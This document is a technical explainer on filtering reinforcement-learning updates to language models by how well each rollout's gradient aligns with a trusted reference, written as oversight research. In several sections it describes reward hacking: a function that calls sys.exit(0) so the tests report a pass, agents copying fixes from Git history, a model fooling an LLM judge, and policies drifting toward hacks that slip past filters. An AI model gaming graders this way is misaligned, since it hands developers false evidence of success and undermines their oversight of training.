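# Filtering Policy Gradient Updates by What They Would Teach

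## What a policy gradient update teaches and why one would inspect it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining to fit a model to human preferences and to improve it at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The adjustment follows a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which to move them all. Gradient screening means examining that vector before it changes the model, then applying, altering or discarding it. An overseer who could do this well would stop a model from learning a harmful behaviour, instead of looking for it afterwards.

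### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

The model being trained is a *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, together with the reward it received. For a model that uses tools, the attempt includes every command it ran. The reward is a number, which in coding tasks is often 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 if it fails.

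Raw rewards make a noisy training signal, and a reward of 1 means little on a task that the model always solves. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the policy would get on average. The difference is the *advantage* $A$. The policy gradient over a batch of $B$ rollouts is then

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

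Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the policy gradient formula as a product of two terms. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, and the advantage measures how good the response was. The update therefore raises the response's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value.

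This formula is a sum, which is its most important property for screening. Each rollout contributes its own term, $g_i = A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$, which an overseer can in principle compute, inspect on its own, and remove or rescale.

### PPO and GRPO

Strictly, the formula holds for only one step, because the policy then differs from the one that produced the rollouts. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes it safer to take several steps on one batch. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, so a sample stops reinforcing an action once that action has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and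 the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. PPO usually takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts future reward, so errors in those predictions also cause errors in the advantages.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token (word or word fragment) in that response. If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

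If all eight attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the group contributes no policy gradient at all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put this in closed form. For rewards of 0 or 1, with $k$ successes in a group of $G$, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and the failed responses. The factor in front is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent in this way. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards such groups and samples others until the batch is full. Adding that step raised the model's accuracy on the AIME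 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. This is filtering for efficiency in its purest form, since the discarded groups would have taught nothing anyway.

The same arithmetic can reinforce cheating when the reward is exploitable. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, the largest a single rollout in a group of eight can get. If that attempt passed by cheating, the update reinforces the cheating with that full advantage and makes the seven honest failures less likely. Once all eight attempts cheat and pass, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no gradient to inspect or to undo the habit.

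### What a step does to another objective

Suppose an overseer cares about some second quantity $f(\theta)$, where higher is better. It could be the expected score on a small set of tasks with carefully checked answers, or the log-probability of an honest response to a given prompt. The only requirement is that $f$, or a workable stand-in for it, has a gradient. Now take a step of size $\eta$ along one rollout's gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

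$$f(\theta + \eta g_i) = f(\theta) + \eta \, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i + O(\eta^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2).$$

For a small enough step, the last term is negligible, so the change in $f$ is roughly the step size times the dot product of the rollout's gradient and the *reference gradient*, $r = \nabla f(\theta)$, which is the gradient of the objective the overseer trusts. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

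In a toy model with two parameters, let the rollout's gradient be $(3, -2)$, the reference gradient $(1, 2)$ and the step size 0.01. The dot product is $3 - 4 = -1$, so the step lowers the trusted objective by about 0.01. It also raises the rollout's own objective, its advantage times its log-probability, by about 0.13, so anyone watching only the training reward would see an improvement.

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the *cosine* of the angle between them, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). In the example it is about −0.12. Two gradients *conflict* when their cosine is negative, which means a small step along one makes the other's objective worse. The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, so unlike the dot product, it does not predict the size of the effect. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and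 colleagues (2026) prefer the cosine for choosing training problems, arguing that training usually normalizes gradients anyway. They also prove that with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the expected length of a problem's gradient but not its expected direction.

The derivation predates its use on language models. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, a problem known as data attribution. They worked with losses, which training minimizes. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) restates the result for reinforcement learning, where training maximizes the objective. All gradients here point in the direction that increases the objective. Reversing both vectors leaves the dot product unchanged,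 but reversing only one flips its sign and every conclusion drawn from it, an easy mistake in code that mixes losses and rewards.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step. That is encouraging, but the network was tiny and its training data was fixed. They also point out that the formula needs changing for optimizers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the actual step no longer lies along $g_i$.

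In reinforcement learning, whatever the optimizer, a rollout also affects later training data, because it changes the policy that generates the next rollouts. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that gradients cannot easily trace this indirect effect, because sampling is random and not differentiable, so they limit their estimates to a single round of training. A small dot product in the current round therefore does not rule out a large effect through the data the policy collects later.

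### Reward hacking, and why reading the rollout may not be enough

Reward hacking is getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In one of the coding environments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the grader runs a few assertions on it. A hacking model submits a function that only calls `sys.exit(0)`. When the first test calls this function, the program ends before any assertion can compare an answer. Its exit code is 0, which conventionally signals success, so the grader records a pass.

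The policy gradient formula has no term for how a response earned its reward. Training therefore reinforces a behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent "just as it would reinforce a real solution" (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during training, coding agents looked up the fix in a repository's Git history or copied the target function from leftover build files. The developers removed these leaks, but this only works for leaks they know about.

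Models can keep looking for leaked answers even after the leak is closed. Gui gave current coding models twenty hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with the later history removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, some by searching the whole filesystem. Gui suggests that they learned this as a shortcut in leaky training environments. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training.

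The flaw can also lie in a reward that doesn't come from a test suite. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes every reward used in this kind of training as a proxy for a true reward that nobody can compute, whether the proxy is a learned model of human preferences, a rule or another language model acting as judge. In one of the paper's runs, a small model learned to fool a judge that had been given the correct answers, and the model's true performance collapsed. The usual defence is to penalise the policy's statistical distance from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty). This limits useful learning as well as harmful learning, and some developers have recently dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

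Inspecting gradients is useful even when a reader would spot `sys.exit(0)` immediately, partly because the text of a rollout leaves out the advantage. The advantage determines whether the update makes that text more or less likely. In the group of eight above, the seven failures may be careful, honest attempts with nothing objectionable in their text, yet the update makes the model less likely to write anything like them. Hu and colleagues studied PPO in small simulated worlds and ranked training records by how much each one hurt the agent's expected return. The worst records tended to have badly wrong advantages, many with the wrong sign. In these cases, the value function had scored moves away from the goal as good, or sound moves as bad. The harm there was slow learning, not misconduct, but an overseer who reads only transcripts could likewise miss errors in the advantages.

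Another reason is that one piece of text can teach several lessons. Gui counts a routine look through a project's full history as honest work, even when it happens to reveal later commits. Reinforcing such a rollout might strengthen the model's ability to read code or its tendency to look up answers, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Parameters are also shared across everything a model does, so an update computed from coding tasks can alter behaviour elsewhere. When narrow training, for instance on reward hacks, produces broader bad behaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The dot product estimates the effect on $f$ even when $f$ concerns prompts that look nothing like the rollout, but it gives a number without an explanation and covers only the objectives that somebody thought to measure.

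### Dropping, reweighting and projecting

An overseer who finds a conflict can drop the rollout, which means deleting its term from the sum. A gentler course is to reweight it, multiplying $g_i$ by some factor that depends on its cosine or dot product with the reference. Or the overseer can keep the update and project away the part that conflicts, which researchers call gradient surgery:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r \qquad \text{whenever } g \cdot r < 0.$$

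In the toy example, $(3, -2)$ becomes $(3.2, -1.6)$, whose dot product with $(1, 2)$ is zero. To first order, the step no longer harms the trusted objective, and it keeps nearly all of its effect on the original one. Whether keeping that effect is desirable depends on what the remaining part of the update teaches.

Even dropping a rollout can have different effects, depending on whether the overseer does it before or after GRPO computes the advantages. In the earlier example of one cheat among seven honest failures, if the overseer deletes the cheat's term afterward, the failures keep their negative advantages and the model still learns to avoid honest attempts. If the overseer removes the cheat beforehand, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the group has no effect on the update.

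### Filtering for performance and filtering for oversight

Most work on filtering rollouts or training problems by their gradients aims to speed up training or raise final scores. Yang and colleagues want to learn well from large collections of problems with noisy labels, while Hu and colleagues want higher returns from fewer samples. By that standard, a filter succeeds if average performance improves. It can let some bad rollouts through, because the good ones outweigh them, and it can discard some good ones with little harm.

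Oversight is a harder test. A hack that appears in one rollout out of a thousand barely changes the average score, but GRPO may give that rollout a very large advantage. The behaviour may also be one that nobody anticipated, in which case the overseer can't write an objective for it and can only specify good behaviour and hope that the harmful update conflicts with it. But in a space with billions of dimensions, gradients for unrelated behaviours can easily be close to perpendicular, and an update with a cosine near zero would not be flagged.

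The filter's results also depend on where its reference comes from. Hu and colleagues build theirs from the same rollouts and advantages used in training, which is reasonable when the reward is right and the noise lies in the advantage estimates. But when the reward function reinforces hacks, a hack's gradient tends to align with the reference, and the filter will keep it or even favour it. Yang and colleagues use a separate, trusted validation set, which suits oversight better. It protects the model only to the extent that the set is scored soundly and its problems are relevant to the behaviour in question.

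Finally, unlike a mislabelled mathematics problem, a policy changes in response to the developer's filter, because only the rollouts that pass it shape the next version of the model. If some ways of hacking the reward pass more often than others, training will favour those, even if the model has no intent to evade the filter.

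## Measuring each rollout's gradient and choosing a reference

A screen compares a rollout's gradient with a reference vector based on a trusted objective, and ordinary training produces neither. Training software adds up the gradients of a whole batch as it computes them, so it never stores each rollout's gradient separately, and training doesn't use the trusted objective. To get both vectors, an overseer has to choose what to measure, over which parameters, and how much of the result to store. Each choice limits which harmful updates the screen can find.

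### Token, rollout, group or step

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a rollout's gradient is a sum of token gradients. Adding the rollout gradients for one prompt gives the group's gradient. Adding the group gradients gives the step's gradient, and the sum at each level hides differences among the gradients added.

Measuring one gradient per training step loses the most information, because an overseer can learn which steps mattered but cannot tell apart the rollouts within a step. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per step, and planted a behaviour with a known cause by offering a random half of the rollouts in the first 200 steps a bonus if they contained a nonsense word. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have identified the rollouts that earned the bonus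 with only 55% to 58% precision, compared with 43% to 47% for picking at random from the early steps.

Yang and colleagues give each prompt group one score, computed from the average gradient over all attempts at a training problem. That suits their purpose, because a wrong reference answer affects every attempt at the problem. But it would not help an overseer find one cheating attempt among seven honest failures, because all eight share one score.

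Most screens therefore score the rollout. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) do this for PPO in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*. They avoided GRPO because its group baseline makes each rollout's gradient depend on the others' rewards. If the advantages are held fixed, each GRPO rollout still contributes a well-defined term to the sum, but its score no longer estimates what the update would have been without that rollout.

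Token gradients can reveal a behaviour that is hard to detect in the whole rollout's gradient. In all three of Nautiyal's training runs, the gradient of the nonsense word's own tokens had a clearly positive cosine (0.11 to 0.30) with a target built from that word in real responses. The whole-response gradient did not reliably detect the behaviour, because a few tokens contribute little to a long sum. An agent that works honestly through 200 commands and cheats in one would presumably pose the same problem. But a planted word is an easy case, and a habit such as flattery, which is spread over a whole response, may have no short span to score.

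### Computing one gradient per rollout

Storing the gradients is the first obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters and a buffer of 512 rollouts, the gradients would take up about a terabyte at two bytes per number. The simplest solution is to compute one gradient, take its dot product with the reference, and discard it before starting the next. Shu and colleagues report that this takes 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for their buffer of 512. Yang and colleagues also store only the reference and one candidate gradient at a time, which takes less memory than an ordinary training step. Their method adds about 65% to the compute needed for training, mostly because they score four times as many problems as they train on.

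A shortcut called the *ghost dot product* avoids forming the gradients at all. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, developed it to measure how much each training text contributes to a model. It uses the structure of a neural network's linear layers. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal that backpropagation delivers to its output. The dot product of two such matrices factorises:

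$$\langle \delta a^\top,\; \delta' a'^\top \rangle = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(a \cdot a').$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but the right-hand side requires only two dot products of length 4,096. Backpropagation computes all four vectors anyway, so one backward pass over the training and reference examples together is enough. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found this as fast as regular training when there is enough memory. Hu and colleagues use the same method to filter rollouts.

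The shortcut saves less arithmetic on long rollouts. When both texts have many tokens, the formula sums over every pair of tokens, one from each text, and for a layer of this size the saving disappears at a few thousand tokens. The shortcut also produces a number rather than a vector, so an overseer who later thinks of a new reference must run the backward passes again.

The other way to save work is to measure fewer parameters. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) attaches low-rank adapters to the model and takes gradients only for those. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. At the paper's rank of 32, an adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 262,144 parameters, under 2% of the original. The method places adapters on only five layers, those whose output differs most from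 the previous layer's. Computing gradients took 3.6 times as long with adapters on every layer, and over 40 times as long for the full model. On a set of logic problems, gradients from the five layers also detected hacking better than gradients from every layer, so the omitted layers seem to have added mostly noise.

That result holds for the kind of hacking tested, but a harmful change could lie in parameters that nobody measured. In an extreme case, an early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered about 43 rows of the model's table of token embeddings. The nonsense word's row was not among them, so every score from that version was meaningless. Measuring only the adapters misses nothing if training changes only the adapters, but if training changes the whole model, a dot product computed from part of the gradient can have the wrong sign.

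### Compressing gradients, and the noise this adds

An overseer who wants to keep the vectors can compress them. *Random projection* multiplies a gradient $g$ with $p$ entries by a random matrix $M$ with only $d$ rows:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, M g.$$

If the entries of $M$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average. *CountSketch* also preserves dot products on average, but doesn't need a huge matrix. It uses one fixed hash function to assign each of the $p$ gradient entries to one of $d$ buckets and another to give each entry a plus or minus sign, then adds up the signed entries in each bucket. Entries that share a bucket introduce errors into the dot product, but their random signs make these errors cancel on average.

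When two gradients are nearly perpendicular, either method adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to their cosine. This error is about 0.09 for $d = 128$, 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Wang, Pham and colleagues use, and 0.004 for Nautiyal's 65,536 buckets. Nautiyal rejected 128 dimensions because the noise would have been about as large as the signal.

The error matters most for screens that keep or drop a rollout by the sign of its score. Suppose the true cosine is −0.03 and the noise is roughly normal. At 128 dimensions, the measured cosine would be positive about 37% of the time, and the rollout would pass. At 65,536 dimensions, this would almost never happen.

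Compression often adds less noise than sampling, because a policy gradient is estimated from a limited number of samples. Yang and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of training problems and a validation set twice, with fresh responses each time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Most of their experiments use only 16. They argue that a rough ranking is enough for choosing the better quarter of a large pool, and their results support that, but it would be weak evidence that a particular problem teaches something harmful. When a screen scores the same rollouts that training will use, their gradients are exactly what enters the update, so only the reference is uncertain.

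### Adding up influence over several steps

A dot product describes one small step, but training often uses a rollout more than once. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up the contributions. With gradients pointing uphill, as before, the score of rollout $i$ is

$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{j \,:\, i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \frac{\eta_j}{b}\; r(\theta_j) \cdot g_i(\theta_j),$$

where the sum runs over the steps $j$ whose minibatch $\mathcal{B}_j$ contains the rollout, $\eta_j$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of rollouts in the minibatch, and $\theta_j$ are the parameters at that step. Both gradients change as the parameters move. Pruthi and colleagues start from an ideal case in which every step uses a single example, so that the examples' influences add up exactly to the total change in the objective. With minibatches, there is no obvious way to divide a step's effect among its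 members, and the formula splits it according to the dot products.

Computing the sum exactly would mean training on the rollouts first, which defeats the purpose of a screen. Hu and colleagues avoid this by scoring the whole buffer once, at the parameters $\theta_0$ that the policy has when the round begins:

$$\text{score}_i = r(\theta_0) \cdot g_i(\theta_0).$$

If training takes a single step per buffer, this adds only the usual first-order error, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured at under 10% on GPT-2, a small language model. With more steps, the scores go out of date during the round. Shu and colleagues go through their 512 rollouts twice in minibatches of 64, so the last of the 16 updates acts on a policy that has changed 15 times since the scoring. By then PPO may have clipped some rollouts, cutting their gradient to zero, and others may have started to conflict with the reference.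 An overseer can limit the problem by taking fewer steps per buffer or by scoring again partway through.

### Why Adam changes the answer

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to

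$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients have been small gets a larger step for the same gradient than one whose gradients have been large.

Adam's rescaling can reverse the filter's decision. In the toy example from the previous section, the rollout's gradient was $(3, -2)$ and the reference was $(1, 2)$. Their dot product is −1, so a filter would drop the rollout. Suppose past gradients of the second parameter have been about four times as large as those of the first, so that $\sqrt{v}$ is $(1, 4)$. Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which turns the rollout's contribution into $(3, -0.5)$. Its dot product with the reference is now $3 - 1 = 2$, so the step helps the trusted objective.

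At the usual setting, the current gradient supplies only a tenth of the running average $m$, and earlier steps supply the rest. A harmful rollout that gets past the screen therefore keeps pushing the parameters for many steps, even if the overseer drops every similar rollout from then on.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the size of the error. They removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and compared the true effects with predictions from two formulas, one for plain gradient descent and one for AdamW. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.33 for the plain formula and 0.67 for the AdamW formula. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28.

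Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, also find a large gap, though its size depends on the comparison. They report that scores based on plain gradient descent have a correlation of 0.11 with examples' true contributions under Adam and, in a separate comparison, 0.74 with measured changes in the objective. Their own corrected scores have a correlation above 0.99 with those changes.

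Several methods account for Adam's scaling. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes LESS, which extends TracIn with Adam's per-parameter scaling and selects better training data for models trained with Adam. Ding and colleagues treat $m$ and $v$ as fixed during a step. Entry-by-entry scaling breaks the factorisation behind the ghost dot product, so they use a linear approximation that does factorise, and training runs at about 95% of its normal speed. Deng and colleagues follow an example's effect through all later steps, including its effect on $m$ and $v$. This requires a record of the finished run, so it is better suited to investigating a run afterwards than to screening rollouts during training. For a quick check before an update, an overseer can divide the reference vector by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$ once and take its dot product with each rollout's gradient, which gives the same result as scaling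 every gradient instead.

The methods for reinforcement learning mostly don't correct for the optimizer. Hu and colleagues knowingly use plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, while Shu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues train with AdamW but compare unscaled gradients. All three methods improve average performance, so the uncorrected scores are informative, but this doesn't show that any particular rollout's score has the right sign. The two that train with AdamW also use very low learning rates (10⁻⁶). Deng and colleagues found that, in a small digit classifier, ignoring the optimizer accounted for a larger share of the error at lower learning rates. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues tested policy gradients, but the optimizer mismatch may well be the largest correctable error in these screens.

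### Where the reference comes from

Even an exact measurement of a rollout's gradient is only as useful as the reference it is compared with. The reference can come from five sources, which differ most in whether a flaw in the training reward would also corrupt the reference.

| Reference | What it needs | How quickly it goes stale | Independent of the suspect reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written demonstrations | Prompts with good written answers | Slowly; the same text gives a new gradient at any time | Yes |
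| Policy gradient on trusted problems | Problems with checked answers, and new rollouts | Within a few steps | Only with a separate, sound grader |
| Current rollout buffer | Nothing extra | Within the round, but every round brings a new one | No |
| Subspace from clean training | A training run free of exploits | As the policy moves away from that run | Yes, if the clean run's reward was sound |
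| Contrast pairs | Matched good and bad answers | Slowly, while the answers resemble what the policy writes | Yes |

Shu and colleagues compute their reference from demonstrations, as the gradient that raises the average log-probability of human-preferred solutions, including the reasoning. They take these solutions from a dataset's validation split or set aside a tenth of the training data. Performance fell somewhat when they halved this set but was nearly unchanged with three quarters of it. The main appeal for oversight is that the calculation uses no reward. But raising the probability of a text means imitating all of it, including the wording, so a sound solution in an unfamiliar style could score badly and a hack written in textbook prose could score well.

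A policy gradient on trusted problems avoids imitation, because the policy solves the problems in its own way. Yang and colleagues need only problems and answers, and in one experiment ten problems worked almost as well as a hundred. They sample new responses whenever they select data, usually every ten steps. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* instead reuses old responses and reweights them to fit the current policy. Yang and colleagues object that this is noisy once the policy has changed a lot, and that old responses may lack behaviour that emerged later. The second objection is important for an overseer, who needs to see newly emerged behaviour.

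This reference also becomes zero once the policy solves every trusted problem on every attempt, so the problems have to stay hard enough that it sometimes fails. The reference should also be independent of the training reward. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the same language model judged answers to the training problems and the trusted ones. Their reference could expose bad labels in the training set, which is what they tested, but a trick that fools the judge would earn reward on both sets.

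The current buffer is the cheapest reference, but it shares every flaw of the training reward. Hu and colleagues argue that errors in individual advantages average out over many records, which is true only of random errors. Rare exploits are a problem as well as common ones, because each rollout forms part of the reference that judges it. If the reference is the average of all $n$ gradients in the buffer, the score of rollout $i$ is

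$$g_i \cdot r = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j\Big).$$

The first term is never negative and grows with the square of the rollout's advantage. A single hacking rollout with a large advantage therefore gets a positive score even if its gradient is roughly perpendicular to all the others. Leaving each rollout out of its own reference removes that term, but if several rollouts use the same hack, they still raise one another's scores.

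A clean training run can supply several reference directions instead of one. The overseer trains on tasks known to have no exploit, records the gradients, and finds the few perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation. A new gradient's score is the share of its squared length that lies within the subspace these directions span. This tests whether an update resembles ordinary learning, and it requires no description of the harm. But a gradient and its exact opposite get the same score. Gradients from legitimately learning a new skill may also fall outside the subspace, especially once the policy's parameters are far from those in the clean run.

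Contrast pairs are the most specific. For a prompt $x$ with an honest answer $y^+$ and a cheating answer $y^-$, the reference is

$$r = \nabla_\theta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big],$$

so an update that favours the cheat over the honest answer gets a negative dot product. Nautiyal builds a similar target from two sentences that differ in a single word, so that whatever they share, such as fluent English, cancels out. The pairs are cheap to write and involve no reward, but somebody has to know what the cheat looks like, and the examples must resemble the way the policy would actually produce it.

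An overseer can use several references at once. With stored sketches, each additional reference requires only one short dot product per rollout. Keeping the scores separate is safer than averaging the references, because averaging can hide a conflict between them. For example, a rollout with dot products of 5 and −2 against two references scores 1.5 against their average.

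## Dropping or reweighting rollouts by gradient alignment

Once every rollout has a score, the overseer needs a rule for turning the scores into a training batch. Four published algorithms use different rules: iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), influence-based online experience selection (InfOES), influence-guided PPO (I-PPO) and GradAlign. None of their developers tested the method against a known exploit.

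| Method | What it scores | Reference | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | Single PPO records or rollouts | Policy gradient on the same buffer | Dot product | Drop a chosen share of the negative scores |
| InfOES | Rollouts | Policy gradient on eight prompts, using the training reward model | Dot product | Drop the lowest 15% |
| I-PPO | Rollouts | Gradient toward human-written solutions | Dot product | Drop all negative scores and weight the rest by score |
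| GradAlign | Training problems | Policy gradient on trusted problems | Cosine | Keep the top quarter |

### Filtering with the training reward

IIF adds a filtering step to each round of PPO. Hu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the current policy and collect a buffer. In their control tasks it holds 2,048 records, each a single action in a single state with its estimated advantage.
2. Compute the reference, which is the policy gradient on the same buffer.
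3. Score each record once, by the dot product of its gradient with the reference.
4. Take the records with negative scores and drop the worst share $p$ of them.
5. Train on the remaining records, collect a new buffer with the updated policy, and repeat.

IIF matched the best performance of ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds on six control tasks, ranging from a small grid world to a two-legged walking robot. Dropping a similar number of records at random did worse than ordinary PPO, so the gain came from which records IIF dropped. Hu and colleagues tried several values of $p$ and report results for the best one on each task, so the reported savings are somewhat larger than a user could count on in a new task.

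They also tested the filter one round at a time. They removed all the negative records from a buffer, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with training on the full buffer. Filtering usually raised the policy's return. But in one round of a driving task, ordinary PPO had made the policy worse, and filtering lowered the return further. The filter's reference came from the same bad batch of estimates as the update.

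One experiment used IIF to train a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. IIF dropped about half the rollouts, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. The model also converged in fewer than half as many rounds, so total training time fell about fourfold. A different classifier, applied to different prompts, also rated the filtered model's text as less toxic, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to exploit flaws in the first classifier. The result depended on building the reference from only the advantage at the last token of each response. When the reference used every token's advantage, the model improved faster at first but ended up no better than with ordinary PPO.

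*Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents InfOES, which trains models to be harmless or helpful using a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). In each round, the policy answers eight separate prompts that represent the chosen goal, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy gradient from those answers serves as the reference. InfOES then drops the 15% of training rollouts whose gradients have the lowest dot products with this reference. Across two language models and three reinforcement learning algorithms, it matched the best result of ordinary training in about 20% fewer steps, while scoring added about 8% to the computing time of each round.

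Gong and colleagues also tested whether low-scoring rollouts are harmful or just less useful. They trained one model on the lowest-scoring quarter of its rollouts, another on a random quarter and a third on the highest-scoring quarter. The smaller of their two base models had an average test reward of −3.08 before training. After training, the average was −4.49 with the lowest quarter, −2.04 with the random quarter and −1.76 with the highest. Training on the lowest quarter was worse than no training, and the pattern was the same for the larger base model. This is good evidence that the scores rank groups of rollouts correctly, at least by the reward model's standard.

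One of Gong and colleagues' case studies uses a prompt about how to humiliate someone in public. The policy responded with advice about treating people kindly, and the reward model scored the response −1.02, which the researchers count as incorrect feedback. The rollout's influence score was −0.53, low enough to mark it as harmful to the harmlessness goal. So a reference computed with a faulty reward model can reveal some of that model's mistakes, as long as the model does not make the same mistakes on the reference prompts.

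### Why this cannot be expected to expose reward hacking

In reward hacking, the reward makes the same mistake every time. Consider a task with a pass-or-fail grader. Let $p_h$ be the probability that an attempt passes by hacking, and $p_s$ the probability that it passes by solving the task. A policy gradient computed with this grader points, on average, toward a higher total pass rate, so the reference is proportional to $\nabla p_h + \nabla p_s$. Among hacking rollouts, the average gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla p_h / p_h$. If they all have the same positive advantage $A$, their average score is proportional to

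$$\frac{A}{p_h}\left(\lVert \nabla p_h \rVert^2 + \nabla p_h \cdot \nabla p_s\right).$$

The first term is never negative, because hacking raises the reward that defines the reference. The score can be negative only if learning to hack conflicts with learning to solve the task strongly enough to outweigh the first term.

Suppose the average log-probability gradients of hacks and honest solutions are equally long and have a cosine of −0.2. Hacks then get negative scores only when they make up less than a sixth of the passing attempts. When they make up more than five sixths, the honest solutions get negative scores and the filter drops those instead. If the policy cannot solve the task honestly, $p_s$ and its gradient are close to zero, and the filter keeps the hacks no matter how rare they are. This is a serious gap because only a hack can earn reward on an impossible task.

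IIF could even remove errors that happen to discourage reward hacking. PPO's value function sometimes causes a successful action to get a negative advantage by mistake. If the action is a hack, the mistake helps because the update makes the hack less likely. But judged by the flawed reward, it is the kind of error that IIF removes.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler reference, the average gradient of the current minibatch. The paper states that this assumes most gradients in the batch together point in a useful direction. Leaving each rollout out of its own reference, the remedy described earlier, did better in most of the paper's experiments. But the assumption still fails when many rollouts use the same hack.

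A reference from outside the suspect training run avoids this problem. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) estimates a few trusted directions from a short training phase on clean data and keeps only the part of each later update that lies along them. The flawed reward rose more slowly than in ordinary training, and the true reward stayed much more stable. This shows that information from clean training can restrain hacking, but because the method projects updates instead of dropping rollouts, it gives little evidence of how well a filter would work with the same reference.

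### Demonstrations as the reference

I-PPO uses the demonstration gradient described earlier as its reference. In each round, Shu and colleagues have the policy write eight answers to each of 64 questions, score each rollout by the dot product of its gradient with the reference, and drop those with a negative score. They weight each remaining rollout by its score divided by the average remaining score. Training stops when no rollout in the buffer has a positive score.

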